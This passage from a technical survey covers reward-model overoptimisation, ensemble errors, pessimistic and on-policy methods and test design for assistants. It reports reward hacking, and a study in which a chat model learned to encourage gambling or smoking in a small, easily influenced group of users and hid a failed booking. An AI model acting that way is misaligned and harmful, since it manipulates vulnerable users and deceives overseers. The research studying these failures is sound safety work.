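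In the two smaller cubes, both learned rewards transferred better than the policies trained alongside them. A reward can specify what to achieve in places where the old policy hasn't learned to act well. In the largest cube, a new policy trained on the BC-IRL reward still did better than the old BC-IRL policy, but a new policy trained on the AIRL reward did slightly worse than the old AIRL policy. The way a reward is learned therefore affects how far beyond the demonstrations it remains useful. This was a favourable case because the right reward depends only on the distance to the goal, and a person's taste in dinners or essays is unlikely to have such a simple form.

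### How far a policy can follow a reward model

The best-known measurements for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human judgements would have cost too much, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of these proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

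They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and the alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The gain in gold score followed these formulas, where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation:

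best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at 2.7 times that distance. The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't be used to detect the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

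Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could safely move further. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't. A KL penalty acted like stopping early, in that the gold score at a given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

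The experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimisation as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

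### What more comparisons add

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the gain that any policy can achieve with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the probability that any given answer suits the new prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. In this model the answers' rewards are independent, so the comparisons give no information about answers that weren't compared. At best, the policy chooses the highest-reward answer among the compared answers that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ ·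 √(2 · ln N) above the mean.

When data are the limiting factor, the gain therefore grows very slowly. With p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the limit by 11%, and doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with ln(pM), because a smaller K misses some of the possible improvement and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

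In their experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The researchers recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, one based on ln M for 99.0%, one based on √M for 80.3%, and a straight line for 57.1%. This is strong evidence that the peak grows slowly with M, but the first two curves are hard to tell apart for this proxy. When the labels were noisy, the √(ln M) curve accounted for about 95 to 96% of the variation.

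Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning. They also used the gold model to find the peak, which a developer with only a proxy can't do. Unlike the reward model in the theory, a real one generalises from rated answers to unrated ones. This makes it useful on new prompts, but can also cause it to score an unrated answer too highly.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to the growing difference between the policy being trained and the older policy whose answers the reward model learned from. It shows that standard training may not find the optimal policy, however many comparisons it uses. If a reward model is too simple to match the true reward everywhere, more answers from the older policy only make it more accurate on answers of that kind.

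### Noise, shared mistakes and ambiguity

Whether more data would help depends on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues first consider a score that equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Of every extra point in the score, the part that reflects a real improvement is on average

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the assistant improves half as much as its score does, but it never gets worse as the score rises. This kind of noise therefore can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the proxy's failures outside its training distribution. Random errors can cause a fall if they are larger outside that distribution, as they were for the unfamiliar dishes.

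Random errors differ between networks trained on different samples of comparisons, which is why averaging five networks helped in the grid world with two rooms. Averaging doesn't remove a systematic error, because all the networks share it. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, every network may learn that longer is always better, and the assistant will pad its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that smaller models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. More comparisons can correct these errors, but only if they include answers that are too long or apologise for no reason.

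Training data can fit more than one reward, even when the reward model is exactly right on all of it. Suppose an assistant serves a person dinner, and in every training episode the plate ends up empty if and only if the person has eaten. A reward for empty plates and a reward for feeding the person then give the same scores throughout training, and more episodes of the same kind can't separate them. The scores differ once the assistant learns to scrape the dinner into the bin, because that empties the plate without feeding the person.

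*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar case in a grid world. The learned reward differed considerably from the true reward, yet policies trained on either reward earned almost identical returns. In a world with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would have sent the agent to that object.

Most uses of a reward depend only on its average, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, so ambiguity about how the reward varies around that average does no harm. But an ambiguity that was harmless in training can matter with a new user. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for certain kinds of data, every true reward has a counterpart that is indistinguishable from it in training but can take any value wherever an action has different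 consequences after deployment.

A user who behaves differently changes the consequences of the assistant's actions in this way. Suppose training users reply clearly to a question half the time and vaguely the other half. One reward function gives 1 point for a clear reply and −1 for a vague one, and another does the reverse. If we ignore later steps, asking a question is worth 0 on average under both, so a demonstrator would act the same way whichever was true. With a new user who replies clearly 80% of the time, asking is worth 0.6 under the first function and −0.6 under the second. The developer could learn which function is right from raters who scored clear and vague replies separately, but not from more demonstrations with the original users.

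## Keeping the policy where the reward can be trusted, and extending that region

If a learned reward is wrong outside its training data, a developer can keep the policy in the region where the data are good, or collect judgements on answers outside it. The KL penalty is a crude way to do the first, because it penalises all answers that are rare under the reference policy, regardless of how much is known about their quality.

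### Choosing by the lower limit

Pessimism is a more precise method. It judges each option by the lowest value that the data make plausible. Suppose an assistant's records contain 400 dinners of soup, which diners rated 0.70 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and four dinners of fish pie, which they rated 0.90. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the average of n independent ratings lies within

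margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.07 for soup and 0.68 for pie. Soup is therefore probably worth at least 0.63, while pie could be worth as little as 0.22. An assistant that goes by the averages serves pie, and a pessimistic one serves soup.

If the margins hold, the pessimistic choice is worth at least its own lower limit, which is at least as high as the lower limit of any alternative. An alternative's lower limit is at most two margins below its true value, so the loss compared with that alternative is at most twice its margin. Compared with soup, the assistant can lose at most 0.14. To keep the loss against an alternative small, only that alternative needs a small margin. An assistant that picks the highest average can lose the alternative's margin plus the margin of whatever it picked. Since it might pick anything,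 every option needs a small margin. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call the first requirement single-policy coverage and the second all-policy coverage.

The argument carries over to long episodes, even when the records contain only one score for each episode, as when a customer rates a whole conversation. The algorithm of Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, looks for a reward for each step that fits the recorded scores but makes the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded behaviour. The policy then moves towards the actions that still look good. With n recorded episodes of H steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

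H² · √(C(π\*) / n)

where C(π\*) is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy alone. For the same regret, episodes twice as long require 16 times as many recordings, and Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. Comparisons between pairs of whole episodes work about as well as scores. But if an episode counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of recordings needed can grow as 2^H even with good coverage. For a recipe with 20 steps, that is about a million.

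Pessimism works badly for a user whose preferred behaviour is rare in the data. Suppose the averages above are exactly right for a new user, who therefore prefers pie to soup. The assistant serves soup and loses 0.20 every evening. If one recorded dinner in 100 is pie and the averages stay the same, pie's lower limit overtakes soup's only after about 3,800 recorded dinners, 38 of them pie. If the two dishes were equally common, their margins would be equal and the assistant would choose pie immediately. If all new records come from dinners the assistant serves, it keeps serving soup and never collects the pie records that would change its choice.

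The margins also measure only random error. If the 400 soup ratings came from people who love soup, the margin is just as narrow for a user who hates it, so the assistant is wrongly confident in serving that user soup.

### Reward models that disagree

Developers can't count the ratings behind a neural network's score for a new answer, so they often train several reward models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much this helps. They pre-trained a language model five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. With the largest models, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models pre-trained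 with different seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

The researchers combined five reward models at a time, using their mean score, their median, their lowest score, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalises disagreement. The median and the lowest score make sense only if all the models share a zero point, but under the Bradley-Terry model each one's scores can be shifted by a different constant. The researchers therefore added a small penalty during training that pushed the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

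On summaries, choosing the best of several candidates with a single reward model beat the initial policy 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members also differed in pre-training raised it to 90%. How the scores were combined made little difference, and the plain mean was usually among the best methods, so most of the benefit seems to come from averaging out individual errors rather than penalising disagreement. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons scored these results, so it may share some of the errors. A separate language model also rated the ensembles' choices above those of single reward models, but its ratings showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning.

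*UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less computation because their members share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small added modules. The members therefore lack the differences in pre-training that helped most here.

Averaging helps less when the members' errors are more similar. If all errors have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, averaging k models leaves a fraction ρ + (1 − ρ)/k of that variance. With independent errors, averaging five models leaves 20%. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging five leaves 84%, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 80%.

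Eisenstein and colleagues found that the members of the more diverse ensembles shared errors after reinforcement learning. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the assistant's comparison data, but about half of its answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. All the ensemble members scored these changes as improvements. Members' scores tend to differ on borderline cases near their training data, but far away from it they may all extrapolate in the same direction.

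Later evidence suggests that shared errors are common. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), features such as verbosity had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. Outside reward modelling, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the language models that answered a multiple-choice law question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have done worse than the best model partly because it counted weaker models equally.

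### New judgements on the current policy's answers

Raters can correct an error that all the models share if they see the answers that exploit it. In on-policy collection, the current policy generates the answers, raters compare them, and the policy trains on the new comparisons before the next round. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why this can work much better than comparing only the initial policy's answers. They analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

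Let r be a limit on the distance between the current policy's parameters and those of the target policy, and C(r) the worst coverage factor of any policy within that distance. The factor is similar to the coverage ratio, but it compares how much the answers' features vary under the two policies. After a round with n comparisons, and ignoring logarithms, the new limit is

new r² = A · C(r) / n

where A does not change between rounds. As the policy gets closer to the target, C(r) falls, so the next n comparisons are more informative. For illustration, take C(r) = e^(2r), the highest value possible in this theory, with A/n = 0.01 and a starting distance of 3.

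| Round | Distance before | Coverage factor | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 56 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

If all four rounds' comparisons had used the initial policy's answers, the coverage factor would have stayed at 403 and the distance would have fallen only to 1.0. Reaching 0.12 that way would take 66 times as many comparisons. In general, if the starting distance is R, the target distance is ε and the initial coverage factor is C, fixed data need on the order of C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy collection needs on the order of C · ln(R/ε) or R²/ε² comparisons, whichever is larger.

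The first round still needs roughly C comparisons. If the initial policy almost never writes a good answer, raters will almost never see one to prefer. The theory also assumes that the prompts and the source of the judgements stay fixed, and the policy converges to the preferences of whoever supplies those judgements. New rounds therefore cover new answers but not new users.

Kim and colleagues tested the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model in place of human raters. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

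| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.0 |
| Fixed comparisons, three passes | 41.3 |
| On-policy, one round | 39.8 |
| On-policy, two rounds | 43.2 |
| On-policy, three rounds | 45.4 |

In a separate summarisation test with a smaller model, training on fixed comparisons stopped helping after the first pass, while on-policy training kept improving the model over five rounds. But the on-policy model received new labels each round, five times as many in total, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from better-placed comparisons and how much from having more of them.

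New data also don't fix a method whose penalty moves with the policy. REBEL, one of the methods in the chat experiment, measures distance from the previous round's policy instead of the initial one, so the emphasis on high scores builds up from round to round. Its win rate fell from 43.8% after three rounds to 42.9% after five, while the win rate of a version that corrected for the build-up rose to 44.1%. Both differences are small, but they are in the direction the theory predicts.

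### Asking about behaviour that has not happened

On-policy collection reveals a mistake only after the policy has made it. That may be acceptable for a draft answer that only a rater reads, but not for a robot near a hot stove. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) asks people to judge imagined behaviour before deployment. Its method, ReQueST, first learns a model of what situations look like and what follows from each action, using recordings of random actions. It then uses this model to construct short sequences of behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of reward networks learns from the labels, and the process repeats.

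Each round includes four kinds of question:

- Behaviour on which the networks disagree most, because the answer is likely to change their predictions.
- Behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which exposes false high scores.
- Behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which provides examples of danger that ordinary records rarely contain.
- Behaviour as different as possible from anything already labelled.

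A further term in the calculation favours realistic sequences, and the developer sets how much it counts.

In the main test, an agent had to reach a goal in a square that also contained a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner and rarely came near the trap in the upper right. After deployment it started in the upper right corner and had to get round the trap to reach the goal. The comparison methods collected labels only on what the agent did in training. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time and never completed the task. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

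The questions about places with high predicted reward helped correct an error. The first examples showed the goal up and to the right of the start, so the networks at first predicted even higher rewards beyond it, in the far corner. ReQueST queried the simulated user about that corner, the user labelled it neutral, and the networks stopped predicting high rewards there.

This test favoured ReQueST, because the researchers supplied the model of movement by hand and let each question jump from the start to any point in the square, so questions could reach the trap from the beginning. In another test, the reward model had to recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training on 5 to 9, but the program that generated the questions had already learned from images of all ten digits. ReQueST can generate questions only about situations that its model can produce. In both tests, its advantage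 disappeared when the researchers evaluated the reward model under the training conditions, where ordinary questions worked as well or better. ReQueST did better than ordinary questions in a car-racing game with the same starts in training and deployment, mostly because the ordinary questions were repetitive and rarely showed unsafe states. But the researchers had to restrict its questions in that game to realistic sequences, because the others were incomprehensible. All the users were simulated.

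A language model can easily write hypothetical conversations, but choosing the useful ones may be difficult. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which selecting comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better for language reward models than selecting them at random. This weakens the case for choosing questions by disagreement in chat, but not the case for asking about the answers with the highest scores.

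### Reading a stated reward in its context

Sometimes a developer has written down a reward function and nobody is available to answer questions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to state a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

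P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

A higher β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

In their example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training map has none. The robot would behave the same way in training whatever the value of lava, so her stated reward provides no evidence about that value, and the robot's belief about it doesn't change.

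Suppose reaching the target adds 1 to the reward and each cell of dirt subtracts 0.1. A short route crosses four cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses eight cells of dirt. Alice's reward gives lava a weight of 0 by default, but the robot assigns equal probability to −5, 0 and +5.

| True value of the lava cell | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −4.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
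| +5 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

A robot that takes the stated reward literally compares 0.6 for the short route with 0.2 for the detour and drives into the lava. A robot that averages over the three possibilities does the same, because the average for the short route is also 0.6. Uncertainty changes the decision only if the robot is cautious, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case. It then compares −4.4 with 0.2 and takes the detour.

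In their simulations, this robot avoided lava that the literal one crossed. It also coped with an ambiguity like that of the empty plate and the fed person. Two sensors always agreed in training, but after deployment some cells registered as the target on only one of them. The robot went to a target that registered on both. In a harder version, the robot had no sensor for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. It still avoided lava when the reward was based directly on the measurements. When a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, both robots did worse. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot had a harder inference problem, because it tried to reconstruct the reward from the measurements, and the labels are not a weighted sum of them.

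If the unfamiliar cell contained a pot of gold, the robot would avoid it too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops the approach in that direction.

### What each remedy requires

The remedies need different combinations of knowledge about the data, reliable estimates of uncertainty, and further access to people.

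| Remedy | What the data or model must cover | What the uncertainty estimates must do | Further access to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism | One good policy | Give margins that hold for all options | None |
| Ensemble of reward models | Enough to train each member | Show disagreement where the scores are wrong | None |
| On-policy collection | Some good answers from the initial policy | Nothing | In every round |
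| ReQueST | Situations that matter after deployment, in the model that writes the questions | Help choose one of the four kinds of question | Before deployment |
| Inverse reward design | The designer's training situations and a set of possible rewards that includes the true one | Leave the value of anything absent from training open | None after the reward is stated |

When mistakes do little harm and raters are available, as with draft chat answers, on-policy collection has the best support from experiments with language models. It also relies least on uncertainty estimates, which are hardest to trust far from the data. When a single mistake could be serious, the assistant needs to be cautious from the start. A developer can also ask questions about hypothetical behaviour, so that the assistant doesn't have to stay cautious about everything unfamiliar.

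A cautious policy usually gives a user with unusual tastes what most people like. Additional judgements help that user only if they come from the user or from people with similar tastes, and there may be few such people among the raters.

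## Testing whether coverage is enough

Users with unusual tastes may be as rare in a developer's tests as among the raters, so an assistant can fail all of them and still score well. The meaning of a good score depends on what the developer kept out of training and how they chose the test users.

### What each held-out test shows

In the simplest test, the developer sets aside a random tenth of the recorded dinners. Nearly all of these come from kitchens, recipes and people that also appear in training, so the score measures only how the assistant handles another dinner under familiar conditions. To test new starting states, the developer has to keep whole kitchens out of training, and to test new goals, whole recipes. Testing new people requires keeping out everything they did, including their ratings and any recordings that could be used to build the user simulator.

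An assistant that can handle new kitchens and new recipes may still fail at new combinations of familiar kitchens and recipes. To test this, the developer includes every kitchen and every recipe in training but holds out some of the pairs. In the earlier example of ten kitchens with one recipe each, the policy that ignores the request would score 100% on a random tenth of the dinners and 0% on the 90 missing pairs.

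Changing one thing at a time shows the developer what to add to training. Changing everything at once is closer to conditions after release, but it doesn't show which change caused a failure.

Testing with users from the training simulator measures performance on the training distribution, and running more test episodes only makes that measurement more precise. If the simulator never produces an angry user, a million test conversations won't include one. A second simulator, as in the earlier cross-simulator tests, helps only where it produces behaviour the first one doesn't.

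### What 300 users without a failure prove

Suppose a developer tries the assistant with n real users and none of them suffers a serious failure. If a share p of all users would suffer one, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials:

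upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 users, the limit is 0.99%, close to the 1% given by the rule of thumb 3/n. One failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%. It takes 59 users without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

The users have to be independent draws. If 30 people have ten conversations each and failures depend mainly on who the person is, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 300, and the limit for 30 is 9.5%.

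The limit also applies only to the population the sample came from. For a different population with a coverage ratio of 5, the limit rises to 5%.

Testers can also count only the failures they notice. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for it. Testing the assistant for one evening with each of 300 households can't reveal that it makes people's diets worse over a year.

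### A bound for a robot's next partner

In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey try to predict how well a robot will perform with new people from its results with the partners it trained with. Their method, RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), is for a robot that meets the same person many times. In one task, the person and the robot each choose a block for their own tower. The robot can't observe the person's choice, but it gets more reward the closer it reaches to the block that matches the person's.

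One neural network condenses each round into a short code for what the person did. A second network uses the codes from the last four rounds to infer how the person changes their behaviour between rounds, for example by copying the robot or avoiding its last choice. The robot then predicts the person's next choice and acts on the prediction.

The bound uses a cost between 0 and 1, where lower is better. If the robot has trained with N partners and then stops learning, the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

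average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with the N partners + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

KL is the divergence between the learned distribution of codes and the one assumed before training. The margin applies only if new partners come from the same distribution as the N training partners. As with raters, more rounds with the same people don't reduce it. With δ = 0.05, the margin is at least 0.49 for 10 partners and 0.26 for 40. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 1,470 partners even if KL were zero.

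The guarantee may be weaker than the formula implies. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which requires the KL term to account for everything learned from the sample. Here the term covers only the codes, but the networks that produce the codes and choose the actions also learned from the N partners. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the cost with new partners after training. With 40 new partners, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.21.

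Parekh and Losey checked the bound in a simulated game of tag. They trained robots with 10 to 40 partners, stopped the learning and tested each robot with 1,000 new partners from the same distribution. The measured cost stayed below the bound by a wide margin, so the bound was easy to satisfy. In another test, the partners followed rules that people had suggested in an online survey, which differed from the rules used in training. The robot's reward fell at first and recovered over 1,000 more rounds of learning, but most people would not tolerate nearly that many rounds.

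Two studies with real people compared RILI with LILI, an earlier method that assumes everyone reacts to the robot the same way. In the first, 22 people played tag on a screen against a virtual robot that learned from scratch over 15,000 rounds in total. RILI caught them 37% more often than LILI. RILI kept learning from one participant to the next, so the study did not test the bound, which requires learning to have stopped.

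In the second study, a robot arm trained with three kinds of simulated partner and then built towers with 11 people, for 30 rounds with each method. RILI matched the person's blocks more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11. The eleventh person had cycled through the blocks in order with LILI, as one kind of simulated partner did. With RILI, this person started at the two ends and worked inwards, which no simulated partner had done.

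The bound gave no guarantee for these 11 people because they didn't come from the simulated population. One exception in 11 is compatible with an exception rate of up to 36% among similar people. All 11 were men from one university's community, with an average age of 23.

### Rare situations that average reward conceals

A random sample must include many users before rare situations turn up, so a developer can also create those situations deliberately. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where each test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. They had first tried testing Overcooked agents with human partners, but people played so differently from one another that clear results would have required huge samples.

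Each of their tests puts an agent in a situation where the right response is obvious to a person and measures how often the agent manages it in 50 attempts. The tests are of three types:

- State tests use unusual situations in the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on the counter or an agent holding the wrong object.
- Partner tests use awkward behaviour, such as a partner who blocks the supply of onions or insists on walking where the agent is standing.
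- Memory tests use a partner who stands still or moves at random, so the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

The researchers compared the results with the average reward earned alongside 20 partner models that were not used in training. Ten of these models imitated people's recorded behaviour, and the other ten were planning programs with human-like habits such as pausing.

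Starting training episodes from situations in recorded games between people raised the test scores in all but one comparison. Average reward, however, stayed the same for agents that had trained with imitation models and fell for those that had trained with planners. A developer who looked only at average reward would have rejected the change. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests.

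Knott and colleagues also ran the tests on the partner models themselves. The table gives average reward in points and test scores in percent.

| Partner model | Average reward | State tests | Partner tests | Memory tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 71.8 | 21 | 45 | 29 |
| Planner | 77.7 | 81 | 74 | 53 |

The planner earned only 8% more reward but passed the state tests almost four times as often. An imitation model learns only from the situations in its recordings, and ordinary games seldom move far from those situations.

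Unit tests don't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur after release. Even a perfect score rules out only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with several reasonable responses, which are common in chat.

### Harm to a small group of users

An average can also hide harm to people who were well represented in training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to earn high ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users asked for help with problems such as gambling or smoking. Most rated sound advice highly, but a small group gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful habit.

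Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in its members and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from a short profile that described them as easily influenced. When half of the users belonged to the group, it could recognise them by favourite colour alone. When the profiles and first messages gave no clue, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with members of the group and 20% of those with other users.

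Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't reveal the change. With 2% of users in the group, the model scored the same as before training, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harm.

Reporting satisfaction separately for each group wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the affected users gave high ratings to the replies that harmed them, so somebody other than the user has to judge the replies. Williams and colleagues found that language models could do this when the harm was obvious, but could miss subtler behaviour. For example, after a booking failed, one assistant hid the failure by persuading the user not to book.

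The researchers simulated all the users and designed the group's ratings to reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show that such targeting can develop, but not how common it is. More training episodes with the same group wouldn't have helped, because its ratings caused the problem.

A random sample of 300 users would include at least one member of a 2% group 99.8% of the time, so careful reviewers would have a good chance of finding the harm. But 74% of such samples would include no one from a group that makes up 0.1% of users.

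### A test plan for a household assistant

Suppose a developer has a simulator with 50 kitchens and 40 recipes, and recordings and ratings from 1,000 people. Before training the assistant, the reward model or the user simulator, the developer sets aside the material for five tests.

| Test | Kept out of training | What a lower score than in training suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New kitchens | 10 kitchens | Too few starting states |
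| New recipes | 8 recipes | Too few goals |
| New people | All data from 200 people | Too little variety in people's behaviour or tastes |
| New pairs | 256 of the 1,280 pairs of remaining kitchens and recipes | Reliance on the kitchen to guess the recipe |
| Everything new | The same 10 kitchens, 8 recipes and 200 people, used together | Problems that appear only when several things change |

For the tests with new people, the developer builds a separate simulator from the recordings of the 200 people. Unit tests cover situations that neither simulator is likely to produce, such as a smoking pan, a person who leaves the room, or a person who changes their mind halfway through cooking.

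After that, the developer recruits 300 households at random from the expected customers and counts each household once. They define a serious failure in advance, such as an attempt to serve something the person has said they can't eat. Someone checks each dish before anybody eats it. If there are no serious failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate among households like these is about 1%.

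A random sample of 300 will contain few members of small groups, so the developer also recruits directly from those groups. There might be five such groups, including people with allergies and people who accept whatever the assistant suggests. If the assistant doesn't fail with any of 59 people from one group, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate for that group is below 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5% in all five groups, the developer needs 99% confidence for each, which takes 90 people per group without a failure, or 450 in total.

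Besides the mean score, the developer should report:

- how the test users were recruited and how long they used the assistant
- the number of failures and the upper limit, for the whole sample and for each group
- the score on each held-out test next to the training score
- the results of each type of unit test
- how often a user was satisfied but an independent reviewer found a serious failure.

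If the test reveals a failure and the developer retrains the assistant to correct it, the next test needs 300 new households. The first 300 have influenced training, so a perfect result with them would no longer support the 1% limit.
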